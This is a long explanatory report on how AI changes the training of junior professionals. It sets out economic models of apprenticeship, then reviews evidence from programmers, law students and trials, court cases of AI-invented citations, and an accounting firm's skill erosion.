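In the 1960s, the economist Gary Becker asked who pays for training in general skills, those useful to many employers, such as reading contracts. If a law firm spends a year teaching an associate to read contracts well, she becomes more valuable to other law firms too. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her a higher salary, and the first firm must either match it or lose her. Either way, the first firm cannot recover the cost of the training, so it has little reason to pay for it.

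In Becker's account, the associate has a reason to pay for the training herself because she gains from it. She can do this by, for example, accepting a low salary while she learns. But she may not be able to pay enough. Most graduates have little money, and a bank that lent to her could not repossess her knowledge as it could a house. She also cannot make a binding promise to pay the firm back later, since she could leave once she knew enough.

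Firms do pay for some general training. Garicano and Rayo (2013) note in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* that economists have explained this by imperfections in the job market. Rivals may be few or unable to tell how well an employee has been trained, or she may find it hard to change jobs. The firm can then keep her while paying her less than her work is worth, which gives it some return on the training. AI does not obviously remove any of these imperfections, so Becker's problem suggests that firms will train too little, but not that they will stop.

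### The training bargain

Professions have also used a training bargain, in which juniors provide cheap routine labour in exchange for training. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, gives the examples of investment bank interns correcting spreadsheets and medical residents drawing blood. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a post by Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics. The associate earns less than she brings in, and the difference pays for her training.

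Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern, studied why an associate doesn't leave as soon as she has learned something. They argue that she stays because the firm always has more to teach her. This gives the firm a reason to teach slowly, since if she learned everything in her first year, she would have no reason to stay for a second year.

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) shows that the most profitable arrangement follows a "1/e rule", where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. The expert first teaches the novice, for free, just enough to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of what a fully trained person produces. The novice then earns the rest of the knowledge with her labour.

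A simplified version shows where the 37 percent comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces one unit of value a year, and people discount the future at a rate r, so a unit received in T years is worth e^(−rT) today. An associate with T years of training left will stay only if finishing is worth at least as much to her as leaving now, so she will leave if she can already produce more than e^(−rT) a year.

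The partner who trains the associate keeps everything she produces until she finishes. If the partner always teaches her as much as possible without her leaving, each year of her output is worth e^(−rT) when discounted to the start, where r is the discount rate and T is now the full length of the training. The total is T × e^(−rT). Longer training gives the partner more years of output, but the associate has to start with less knowledge and so produces less in each of them. The total is largest when T is 1/r, and she then starts at e^(−1), or 37 percent, of a fully trained associate's output. The training lasts ten years at a discount rate of 10 percent and twenty years at 5 percent, because more patient people accept a longer wait.

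These apprenticeships are longer than necessary. In the model, the expert could teach everything at once and holds knowledge back only to get paid. Real associates earn a salary while they train, so the partner keeps only part of what they produce, but the partner has the same incentive to prolong the training.

### What happens when AI does the junior's work

AI reduces the value of a beginner's work. In Becker's account, a firm is reluctant to train a junior because she may leave once she is skilled. Garicano argues that firms now also have less reason to hire her before she is skilled, because software can do her routine work. Without that work, the firm bears the full cost of her training and still risks losing her to a rival.

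He calls the point at which she becomes useful again the supervision threshold. People below it compete with AI but cannot supervise it, while those above it can use AI to do much more. Drafting a standard confidentiality agreement and writing a short program to clean data are below the threshold. Noticing that an unusual business needs its own contract wording, or that AI-written code has a subtle security flaw, is above it. The threshold rises as AI improves, so each year's graduates need more skill before anyone wants to employ them.

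The threshold is probably less sharp in practice than Garicano describes. Kahneman and Klein found that people are often expert at some tasks in their profession and not at others, so an associate might be able to supervise AI on leases long before she can on tax clauses. A firm could then hire her for the leases and train her in the rest.

AI may also make experts more productive, which gives a junior more to learn and makes her more valuable towards the end of her training. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes a race between two effects: AI raises what a junior must know to be of any use, and it raises what she can produce once she is fully trained.

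In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) define an expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the expert as it was before AI. If it is below e, training may be less profitable than before.

The limit is e because of the 1/e rule. If the ratio is 3, a novice needs to produce 33 percent of a graduate's output to beat AI. The expert would have taught her enough to produce 37 percent at the start anyway, so AI does not disrupt the bargain and the training takes as long as before. If the ratio is 2, she needs to reach 50 percent, so the expert has to give away more knowledge and has less left to sell.

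With a ratio of 2 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the same simplified arithmetic gives a training period of about 7 years instead of 10. If AI has not changed what a graduate produces, the expert earns only about 6 percent less than before. If AI has also raised the graduate's output by 10 percent, the expert earns about 4 percent more than before, even though the ratio is well below e. A ratio of 1.2 is much more serious, because training then lasts less than two years and the expert's earnings fall by almost 60 percent.

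So training can survive a ratio below e, depending partly on the cost of taking on a beginner. Garicano (2025) says in a set of slides, *AI and the Future of Talent*, that the risk of collapse is greater when these costs are high. A firm that barely broke even on its juniors before AI might stop hiring after a 6 percent fall, while one that earned a lot from them would probably carry on. Juniors who still get a place benefit from the shorter training because they spend less time paying for what they learn.

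The ratio will be hard to measure. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company could compare what a highly trained employee produces with AI to what AI produces alone. Garicano and Rayo defined the ratio this way in an earlier abstract. A company might be able to measure this for customer support calls, but a senior lawyer's contribution to a deal is hard to separate from her colleagues' work, her firm's reputation and the client's decisions.

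### Learning from weaker experts

Training could also get worse even if junior hiring doesn't fall. In the June 2026 version of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide assumes that novices learn by working beside an expert and eventually become exactly as good as that expert. The next generation's knowledge then depends on which experts have juniors.

Suppose 100 novices enter a profession and each project needs one expert and five novices. The best 20 experts employ all 100 novices. Software then takes over a fifth of the routine work, so each project needs only four novices. The best 20 experts now employ 80, and the other 20 work for the next five experts, who could not make money at the wages novices earned before. All 100 still have jobs. Output rises at first, because the software is better at the routine work and five more experts are running projects.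 But a fifth of the novices now learn from weaker mentors and later pass on weaker skills to the novices they train.

In Ide's model, the displaced novices would gain from staying with the best experts, but they can offer only their labour in return, and wages cannot fall below zero. Many real juniors already work as much as they can. Ide notes that junior investment bankers routinely work 100 to 110 hours a week. The experts earn nothing from what their former juniors later produce, so they have no reason to keep more juniors than they need.

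The same software could have the opposite effect if it also saved experts time. If each of the top experts could run 50% more projects, each would need six novices rather than four. The best 17 or so could then employ all 100 novices, and the average novice would learn from a better mentor than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better than this scale effect. AI may not yet save experts much time, or experts may be unable to attend to more projects at once, since a lawyer who gets her drafts faster still has to read them.

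Some evidence suggests that a first job matters this much. Ide cites studies in which a weak job market or chance changes in large firms' hiring led young people to different employers, with lasting effects on their earnings and skills. There is much less evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker firms, and for this Ide relies on press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. The loss would be smaller than the model implies if mid-tier firms give juniors more responsibility or more of a partner's time.

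### Hiring freezes and lost cohorts

Guido Friebel and colleagues look at how many experts firms will have rather than how good they will be. In their model, each firm has a fixed number of tasks to complete. Seniors can do more tasks than juniors, and each year some juniors learn enough to become seniors. If AI makes everyone more productive, existing seniors can do more of the work, so firms freeze junior hiring. Juniors who enter the market during the freeze are a "lost cohort" with little chance to work or learn. As seniors leave and too few people replace them, firms start hiring juniors again, and the next cohort benefits from the shortage. If AI's effect on productivity is large enough, hiring can swing between freezes and surges several times before it settles.

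Firms in this model freeze hiring even though their managers are not short-sighted. A firm can always hire seniors from elsewhere, so the number of juniors it takes on this year doesn't affect its own value next year, though it does affect how many seniors will be available to all firms. In a version where seniors are more productive at the firm that trained them, each firm promotes only its own juniors. Firms still freeze hiring in that version, but doing so lowers their own value later.

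In the model, next year's seniors are this year's seniors who stay, plus the juniors who qualify and stay. For example, a firm might have 100 seniors, of whom 5 percent leave each year, and 50 juniors, of whom an average of 10 percent become seniors each year. Five seniors leave and five juniors replace them, so the number of seniors stays at 100. If the firm keeps only 25 juniors, it gains 2.5 seniors a year, and the number of seniors after t years is 50 + 50 × 0.95^t, which falls toward 50.

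| Juniors | New seniors per junior each year | Seniors after 10 years | Seniors after 20 years | Seniors in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 80 | 68 | 50 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 80 | 68 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If a firm with 100 seniors cuts its juniors from 50 to 25, it loses only two or three seniors in the first year, so nobody may notice for some time. Recovery is also slow. If the firm returns to 50 juniors after ten years, it has 88 seniors ten years after that. To have 100 by then, it would need about 65 juniors throughout the second decade.

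Keeping 50 juniors who learn half as much has the same result as keeping 25 who learn as much as before. But if AI helps juniors learn twice as fast, 25 are enough. Friebel and colleagues find that, of the changes they consider, only faster learning permanently reduces the number of juniors per senior. A lasting fall in that number could therefore be a sign that training has improved.

A firm with fewer seniors does not always have a shortage, either. If AI lets each senior do 50 percent more work, the 68 who remain after twenty years can do as much as 102 did before. The firm runs short only if it needs more senior judgment than those who remain can supply with AI's help.

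### The human-capital trap

A firm's decision to automate also affects what people in the rest of its industry can learn. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people learn by doing tasks and learn faster when more tasks are left for them to do. AI slows learning by taking over some entry-level tasks, but it also speeds learning up by helping managers create new ones, such as work on a new product. In an industry with 100 kinds of task, beginners learn more slowly if AI takes over 30 and managers add none, but faster if managers add 40.

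No firm takes into account the whole effect of automation on learning, because the people who learn less will mostly work for other firms. A junior could offer to work for less, as in Becker's account, but her offer alone would not change a firm's decision to automate a task that dozens of people do. Knowing about the problem does not help much. In slides from summer 2026, Afrouzi and colleagues cite a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which 53 percent of business leaders were concerned that AI was slowing the development of junior staff.

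In the April 2026 paper, an industry in which people learn a lot from their work can settle into either of two self-sustaining states. In one, people learn quickly and skilled workers are plentiful, so wages stay low enough that firms automate little, which leaves beginners plenty of work to learn from. In the other, skilled workers are scarce and expensive, so firms automate more and the next generation learns even less. If the technology is cheap enough, firms may automate all the entry-level work, and learning on the job stops. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. Firms earn roughly the same profits in both states, so they have little reason to escape, and workers bear nearly all the cost.

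The proposed remedy is to tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize spending on new ones at the same rate. A tax on all AI could make things worse, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work. But a tax office would struggle to tell the two uses apart, because a law firm, for example, might use the same AI subscription to review contracts and to develop a new service.

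In their summer slides, Afrouzi and colleagues revise this account. They now find that the economy follows a single path, but that it can end up with high or low learning depending on how skilled people are at the start. Firms automate too much only when the technology is moderately expensive. When it is very cheap, even a planner acting in everyone's interest would let workers stop learning. However, the model treats software and workers as interchangeable on each task, and nobody has to check what the software produces. If people still need to check it, letting them stop learning would be much riskier than the model implies.

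*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats verifying AI's work as a skill people learn through entry-level tasks, so automating those tasks also leaves fewer people who can do it. It calls part of this problem the "codifier's curse", in which experts produce the records from which AI learns to do their work, but the AI does not train new experts to replace them.

A 2026 paper by the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar is about knowledge that everyone shares. According to Ide's summary, AI agents can replace people's own effort to learn, which erodes the stock of public knowledge. For example, a programmer who gets an answer from AI may never work out the problem and post her solution for others to find. She loses little, but other programmers have one fewer solution to learn from. Afrouzi and colleagues add that human learning can stop in this model too. Senior professionals also rely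 on shared knowledge, so training more juniors would not fully solve this problem.

### What would show which model is right

The models of junior training disagree about how people become skilled and therefore about what to look for.

| Model | How does a junior become skilled? | What does AI change? | What could researchers check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | An expert teaches her in exchange for routine work | She has less to pay with, but may have more to learn | Whether training gets shorter where AI does more of the routine work |
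| Ide | She works beside an expert | The best experts may need fewer juniors | Whether graduates move from leading firms to weaker ones |
| Friebel and colleagues | She does tasks and has a fixed chance of qualifying each year | Firms need fewer people for the same work, or juniors learn faster | Whether junior hiring recovers once seniors become scarce |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | She does tasks that AI does not do | AI takes over old tasks and helps create new ones | Whether new junior tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear |

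The most important disagreement is over whether routine work teaches juniors or only compensates the firm for teaching them. Garicano and Rayo treat it only as compensation, so a loan, a grant or a binding agreement to work for less after training could replace it. In Afrouzi and colleagues' account, people learn by doing the work, so money alone would not replace it. Research on practice suggests that each view is right about some tasks. Formatting slides mostly compensates the firm, whereas an associate mostly learns when she decides which clauses are unusual and a partner tells her whether she was right.

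Researchers could soon test Ide's prediction that AI will push juniors towards weaker mentors, because the résumés that Hosseini and Lichtinger collected show where people start their careers. If the prediction is right, the share of graduates who start at leading firms should fall most in the fields where AI does most of the routine work, even where total junior hiring is stable. Résumés do not show who supervised whom, so researchers would have to use a firm's standing as a rough measure of the mentor's quality.

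Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms using AI promoted juniors slightly more often. This fits both the shorter training that Garicano and Rayo predict and the faster learning in Friebel and colleagues' model. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the promoted juniors can do without AI. If they are as capable as earlier cohorts were at the same rank, they probably learned faster. If not, their employers may simply have promoted them sooner.

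Job ads are a poor test of whether new junior tasks are replacing old ones, because researchers usually match the ads to standard lists of tasks, which leave out kinds of work newer than the lists.

The surge that Friebel and colleagues predict can't be tested until firms run short of seniors. But researchers could already check whether fear of losing staff to rivals explains the fall in junior hiring. If it does, employers whose staff rarely leave should have cut junior hiring less than others with similar work. If they have cut it just as much, it is more likely because they have enough seniors for now, and they should start hiring juniors again when those seniors begin to retire.

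## What is changing for junior programmers?

Junior programmers have traditionally started with small tasks and moved on to larger ones as their colleagues came to trust them. Coding agents can now do many of those small tasks. Three studies from 2026 describe how this is changing the work of juniors and the people who train them. All three rely on what people told researchers, so they are better evidence of how the work has changed than of how much anyone learns from it.

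### The old path

A new programmer usually begins by fixing small bugs and writing tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, often label suitable jobs "good first issue". The new programmer submits each fix for code review, in which a more experienced programmer reads it, asks for corrections and decides whether to add it to the shared program. Later she builds whole features and eventually works on design, such as how to divide a system into parts.

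Google Summer of Code is a formal version of this path. It has paired newcomers with mentors in more than 1,000 open-source organisations since 2005, according to *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Newcomers often make a few small contributions before they apply. Those accepted receive a stipend to work on a larger project, with a mentor reviewing their code, and some later return as mentors.

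### Which steps agents have taken over

Technology companies say that AI now writes much of their code. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said in June 2026 that most engineers at Amazon no longer write code by hand, but he gave no percentage, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. In a later interview, published in Ta Nea's *«Θα γεράσει το προσωπικό σας και θα μείνετε χωρίς ιδέες»* (2026), he said that the developers of Quick, Amazon's AI office assistant, don't write a single line without AI. Rohde cites a report by Anthropic that AI wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, its coding tool. These are the companies' own claims, and both companies have a reason to publicise such claims because they sell coding agents.

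Garman also described agents that write the tests and install security fixes, but he said Amazon did not yet fully work this way. Its developers still have to oversee new releases, and they spend more of their time deciding what to build. Some Summer of Code contributors also get a first review from AI now, although one mentor found that it caught syntax mistakes but missed errors in the project's own logic. Agents have therefore taken on the most work in the tasks that junior programmers used to start with, and people still do most of the design.

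### What juniors hand over

For *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at companies in Brazil, none with much more than two years in the job. Most said that whether they could check the result mattered more than deadlines or difficulty when they decided whether to use AI. One junior engineer said she used AI only for things she already knew how to do.

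The juniors typically had AI do page layouts, simple database operations, tests and debugging. They tried to make decisions about architecture and business rules (a company's policies on matters such as refunds) themselves. This left them with some of the work that programmers used to take on last, while AI did the tasks that beginners used to start with.

If juniors strictly followed their rule of doing unfamiliar tasks by hand, they would lose little practice. But several described using AI to finish tasks in programming languages they had not mastered or to connect libraries they had never used. One let AI write a business rule he did not understand for a financial project. The client noticed an error in it, and the team had to reverse the operations. The juniors' rule about unfamiliar tasks probably describes their intentions better than their behavior. Nearly all said that AI makes people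 dependent, and nearly all denied that this had happened to them.

Most participants in Bastos and Ribeiro's study thought they learned less deeply with AI, and one said he would never program as well as someone who had grown up without it. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which employers increasingly want juniors who can judge code, while AI takes over the work through which people learned to judge it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which AI users did worst on questions about finding bugs, is consistent with this concern. But Bastos and Ribeiro's study can't show how common the problem is, because it included only 13 people, mostly from one region of Brazil.

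### Questions that seniors no longer hear

In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors said they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. They now ask whether their solution follows the company's rules or fits the design of the system. One said he came with better questions because he could explain why something wasn't working. This saves seniors time, and their discussions with juniors are now about the part of the job that AI has the least information about.

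However, simple questions also show a senior what a junior has not understood. If a junior asks her team leader what an error message means, he learns that nobody has explained that part of the system to her, but he doesn't find out if she asks an AI system instead. Bastos and Ribeiro therefore suggest that mentors should now ask about the basics themselves.

### Code review as teaching

Code review has the same problem, because reviewers use it to learn what a junior understands as well as to check that her code works. Xing and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, studied this by reading the private mailing list for Google Summer of Code mentors from November 2022 to March 2026. They found 15 discussions about generative AI, with 194 replies, all from March 2025 or later. In June and July 2026 they interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen to cover a range of experience and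 opinions about AI.

Reviewers used to be able to infer from a working fix that its author had found the fault and understood enough of the surrounding code to change it. If AI wrote the fix, the reviewer learns only that it works. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then discovered that the person did not know how to use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another said reviews used to go much better because he understood what the contributor had been thinking.

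Juniors may also learn less from a reviewer's comments if they just pass messages between the reviewer and an AI, because the reviewer is then mostly correcting the AI. When one mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, they replied with AI-written answers. Another contributor told the same mentor that they could not submit more work until their AI allowance renewed.

This checking takes time that mentors used to spend on teaching. One mentor described 5,000-line submissions whose authors expected a review within two days. One organisation left the programme because it couldn't manage the extra work.

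Some organisations responded by banning AI for certain work, but mentors found it almost impossible to prove that AI had written something. Others allowed AI as long as contributors understood what they submitted. One mentor checks this by asking "Why did you choose to do it this way" and "How did you check it?" Xing and colleagues favour such rules because the conversation both tests and teaches the newcomer. Since AI can also write the answers, the method probably works best in a live conversation. Some organisations already ask applicants to write code while sharing their screens.

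The researchers did not interview newcomers or test what they had learned. Mentors with bad experiences may also have been more likely to write to the mailing list. Employers will probably find the problem easier to manage than volunteers who meet applicants online do, because a team leader sees a junior's work every day and can talk to her when something looks odd.

### One bug report, two paths

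Juniors might lose the chance to make decisions like the one in this invented example. An online shop's voucher takes $10 off orders of $50 or more. A customer uses one to buy two $30 shirts for $50, then returns one shirt. The shop refunds $30, which is too much. If the shop splits the discount between the shirts, she should get $25. If it withdraws the discount once the order falls below $50, she should get $20. The shop's policy is to withdraw the discount, but this isn't written in the code.

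| Decision | Junior working without AI | Junior using a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the fault? | She places test orders until she sees that it happens only with a voucher | She decides how much to tell the agent, or just pastes in the report |
| What is the cause? | She reads the refund code and finds that it uses the full price | She decides whether to believe the agent's explanation |
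| What is the right refund? | She sees two possible answers and asks a senior | She has to notice that the agent assumed $25 |
| How should the code change? | She corrects the refund formula or has the shop record more about each sale | She accepts the agent's change or asks for another |
| What should the test cover? | She chooses the cases, including a customer who later returns the second shirt and should get $30 | She decides whether the agent's test covers enough |
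| Is the fix ready for review? | She submits it and defends her choices | She submits it and has to explain choices she may not have made |

The junior with the agent has about as many decisions to make as she would without it, but she can skip most of them and still submit a fix that passes its test. Without AI, she has to find the cause before she can write the fix. The test result may also mislead her, because the agent assumed that $25 was right and wrote a test that expects $25, so the code passes even though the refund is wrong. A reviewer who knows the policy would catch the mistake, but if the junior just pastes his comment into the agent, she may never learn why $25 was wrong.

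A more careful junior could get further than she would have without the agent. The agent could find the cause in a few minutes, and she could check its explanation and ask a senior programmer what happens to the discount when an order falls below $50. She could then spend the rest of the morning on the design question of how the shop should record prices. She would still get less practice at tracing faults, which she will need to do herself when the agent can't.

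### Larger problems, or code they cannot debug

The best evidence that AI lets programmers take on larger problems comes from a survey of Microsoft developers in August 2026. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler et al., 2026) analysed 331 answers to an open question about what AI now let people do at work that they couldn't do before. Forty-five percent of the answers were mainly about doing familiar work faster. Another 37 percent described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12 percent described new kinds of work, such as directing agents. One developer who had been limited to the backend, the part of a system that users don't see, could now work on the whole system. Another could get to know unfamiliar code in 30 minutes instead of several days.

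This doesn't show that juniors gain as much, because only 77 of the 331 respondents had worked in the industry for five years or less, and the researchers did not report their answers separately. About 9 percent of the developers invited took part, and the question covered gains but not losses. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

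Xing and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI helped novices write code without making them worse at modifying code by hand. This is encouraging, but modifying a program is a different skill from finding out why it fails.

The opposing worry is that juniors will ship code they cannot debug. Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who approves AI's work but can no longer follow it. One Microsoft developer relied on knowledge of the field to catch AI's mistakes and expected to miss more of them as that knowledge went stale; a junior may never have had it. One of the Brazilian juniors feared that if AI handled the business rules and one went wrong, his team would not even be able to explain the problem to the AI.

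A junior programmer can use an agent to build a feature she could not have built alone, and still be unable to repair it. How much this matters depends on how often agents fail to fix their own mistakes, and on whether someone else on the team can fix them. Her employer can't tell from the finished feature whether she could repair it. As Yao's study of competitive programmers suggested, a manager would have to see what she can do without AI.

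### Garman's case for hiring juniors

Garman, the head of AWS, which sells coding agents, is also a prominent critic of replacing juniors with AI. He called the idea the "dumbest thing" he had ever heard in an interview with the AI investor Matthew Berman, which Devlin (2025) reported in August 2025 in *AWS Boss Calls Replacing Junior Staff With AI ‘Dumbest Thing’*. According to TechRadar's *The dumbest thing I've ever heard*, he argued that juniors are usually the cheapest employees and the most engaged with AI tools, and that companies will have no skilled workforce later if juniors gain no experience now. He stood by the remark in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his view that cutting the lowest-paid jobs first is a poor way to save money. He has since said that some of Amazon's newest staff are among its most productive, partly because they have no old habits to give up.

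Garman said Amazon was hiring 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026, but Platformer points out that the company had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October. Without figures for earlier years, it is unclear whether Amazon is hiring more juniors or fewer, and some of the 11,000 may not be programmers.

His argument about cost compares a junior with a senior, but a firm may compare the junior with an agent that a senior already uses. Some of the Microsoft developers left low-priority coding tasks to agents in the background, and some made small improvements they had put off. A newcomer might once have done some of these tasks, though others might never have been done. If a newcomer has no such tasks to do, the firm bears the full cost of her training, as Garicano argued, however low her salary.

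The argument about the future workforce is stronger, but it leaves open how juniors will gain experience in a company where most engineers no longer write code by hand. Garman says developers still have to understand how software works and how systems fit together. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that juniors could learn some of this from the specifications, tests and standing instructions that developers now write to show AI agents what a good solution looks like. These documents might record some of what seniors know but have never had to explain, as researchers once recorded the cues that nurses used to spot infections. Nobody has yet tested whether reading them teaches juniors to judge code.

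## What is changing for junior lawyers, accountants and financial analysts?

Junior lawyers, accountants and financial analysts mostly depend on other people, such as a supervisor, an opposing lawyer or a tax office, to find their mistakes, whereas a junior programmer can run her code to see whether it works. AI tools can now draft much of what these juniors used to write. The most useful evidence on how this affects their skill comes from a trial with law students and a field study of an accounting firm. Only the trial had fairly encouraging results.

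### How clients paid for young lawyers' training

Junior associates at law firms have traditionally spent much of their time on document review, research memos and first drafts. In document review, an associate reads a client's emails and files during a lawsuit to find what the firm has to hand over to the other side and what it can keep confidential. For a research memo, she finds the cases relevant to a partner's legal question, works out how they fit together and writes an answer. She also drafts contracts and court filings, which a partner corrects. She probably learns more from memos and drafts than from document review, because she has to reach a conclusion and then sees what the partner changed.

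Clients paid for this training through hourly bills. Silicon Continent puts a junior's billable work at about 2,000 hours a year. At the $400 to $600 an hour mentioned earlier, she could bring in $800,000 to $1.2 million a year, less any discounts and unpaid bills.

A law associate who spends ten hours on a memo brings in $5,000 at $500 an hour. If AI cuts the time to three hours, she brings in $1,500. A firm that charges a fixed $5,000 for the memo keeps the saving, but it has to pay for any extra hours she spends reading cases to learn. Under hourly billing, the client paid for those hours, often without knowing how much of the time was training.

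Associates can now put a legal question to research tools such as Westlaw, Lexis and Vincent and get back a summary memo with sources. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode, that they should then ask follow-up questions and check the sources. Associates still have work to do, but they start from an answer instead of having to find one.

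### Trials with law students

Early trials measured only how well people worked while they had AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Newer tools improved quality more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, 127 students (a figure from Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*) completed six legal tasks with Vincent, with OpenAI's o1-preview model or without AI, and both tools significantly improved their work.

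Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, then tested what happens after the AI is gone. About 100 second- and third-year law students took part in their trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026). Each student played an associate whose partner had asked about an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's article that quotes the paper at length, describes four tasks:

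| Task | Time limit | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Used Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without any materials | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, with the first memo to hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Used AI | Used AI |

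The students with AI wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and finished them sooner. They did no worse on the multiple-choice questions, and they wrote better second memos even though they no longer had AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite before the trial.

Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that the AI group's advantage on the second memo disappears after controlling for the quality of the first. He concludes that AI had helped students understand the law, and that they applied this understanding to the second memo. But students also had their first memo to work from, so the AI group may have done better because it had better notes. In that case, the advantage would also disappear after controlling for the first memo's quality. The multiple-choice test is a better measure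 of what students had learned because they took it without notes. It showed no sign that AI harmed their understanding, although six questions are too few to detect a small difference.

The researchers had also told the students in the AI group to read the sources, check the AI's account against them and ask about anything unclear. The more successful AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers worked in a similar way. An associate with a deadline may instead paste in the sources and send off the result without checking it.

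More importantly, the trial tested whether students understood one legal rule, not whether they could work out a new one without AI. Schwarcz expects his students to forget most of the contract law he teaches, but wants them to keep the skill of learning new law. To test that skill, researchers would have to give both groups new cases without AI, preferably months later. All the participants had also already finished at least a year of law school, and Schwarcz is wary of letting first-year students use AI before they have the basic skills. His caution is consistent with the patent-lawyer trial mentioned earlier, in which senior lawyers gained from drafting with AI but juniors on average did not.

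When everyone used AI to revise the second memo, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise. But chance may explain part of the pattern. Any grade is partly luck, so memos that scored unusually high or low the first time would tend to score closer to average the second time. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't separate this effect from the effect of AI.

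### Invented citations in court

Court decisions provide some evidence of how often lawyers fail to check AI's work. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited decisions an AI system had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since collected such cases from around the world. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

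The database listed 2,184 decisions on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Many record only a warning, and Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587.

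These figures cannot show whether lawyers are getting worse at checking, because more lawyers now use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases. Nobody knows how many filings with AI errors go unnoticed. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same point, and cites research in which AI tools built for legal research gave false information 17 to 33 percent of the time.

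Experienced lawyers appear in these cases too. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After being told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

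These failures are closer to the inattention that Bainbridge described in people who supervise machines. They are not examples of never-skilling, because a lawyer who learned the job before AI existed knows how to look up a case. In another New York case, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. The judge found that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist and entered judgment against his client, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

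Most of the AI errors that courts catch in filings take little legal judgment to find. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were invented cases and 20 percent false quotations. Anyone with access to a legal database could have found these by looking them up. The other 26 percent or so misdescribed real cases, which someone can notice only by reading and understanding the decision. Courts probably miss more of these errors because they are harder to spot, and a poorly trained generation of lawyers would be more likely to miss them too.

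The database is therefore good evidence that people skip checks even when they know how to do them, but weak evidence about what juniors can no longer do. Vaquill's list of its fields includes the type of party and the AI tool, but not the lawyer's years in practice. Even if the database recorded experience, it might be that of the lawyer who signed the filing and is responsible for it, rather than that of the person who drafted it.

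### An accounting firm that forgot how

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe that found out by accident that its experienced accountants were struggling with a task they used to do. The firm, which the study calls AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books for other companies. The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, including the firm's software supplier and an outside expert. They had come to ask about automation in general and learned of the problem from the accountants.

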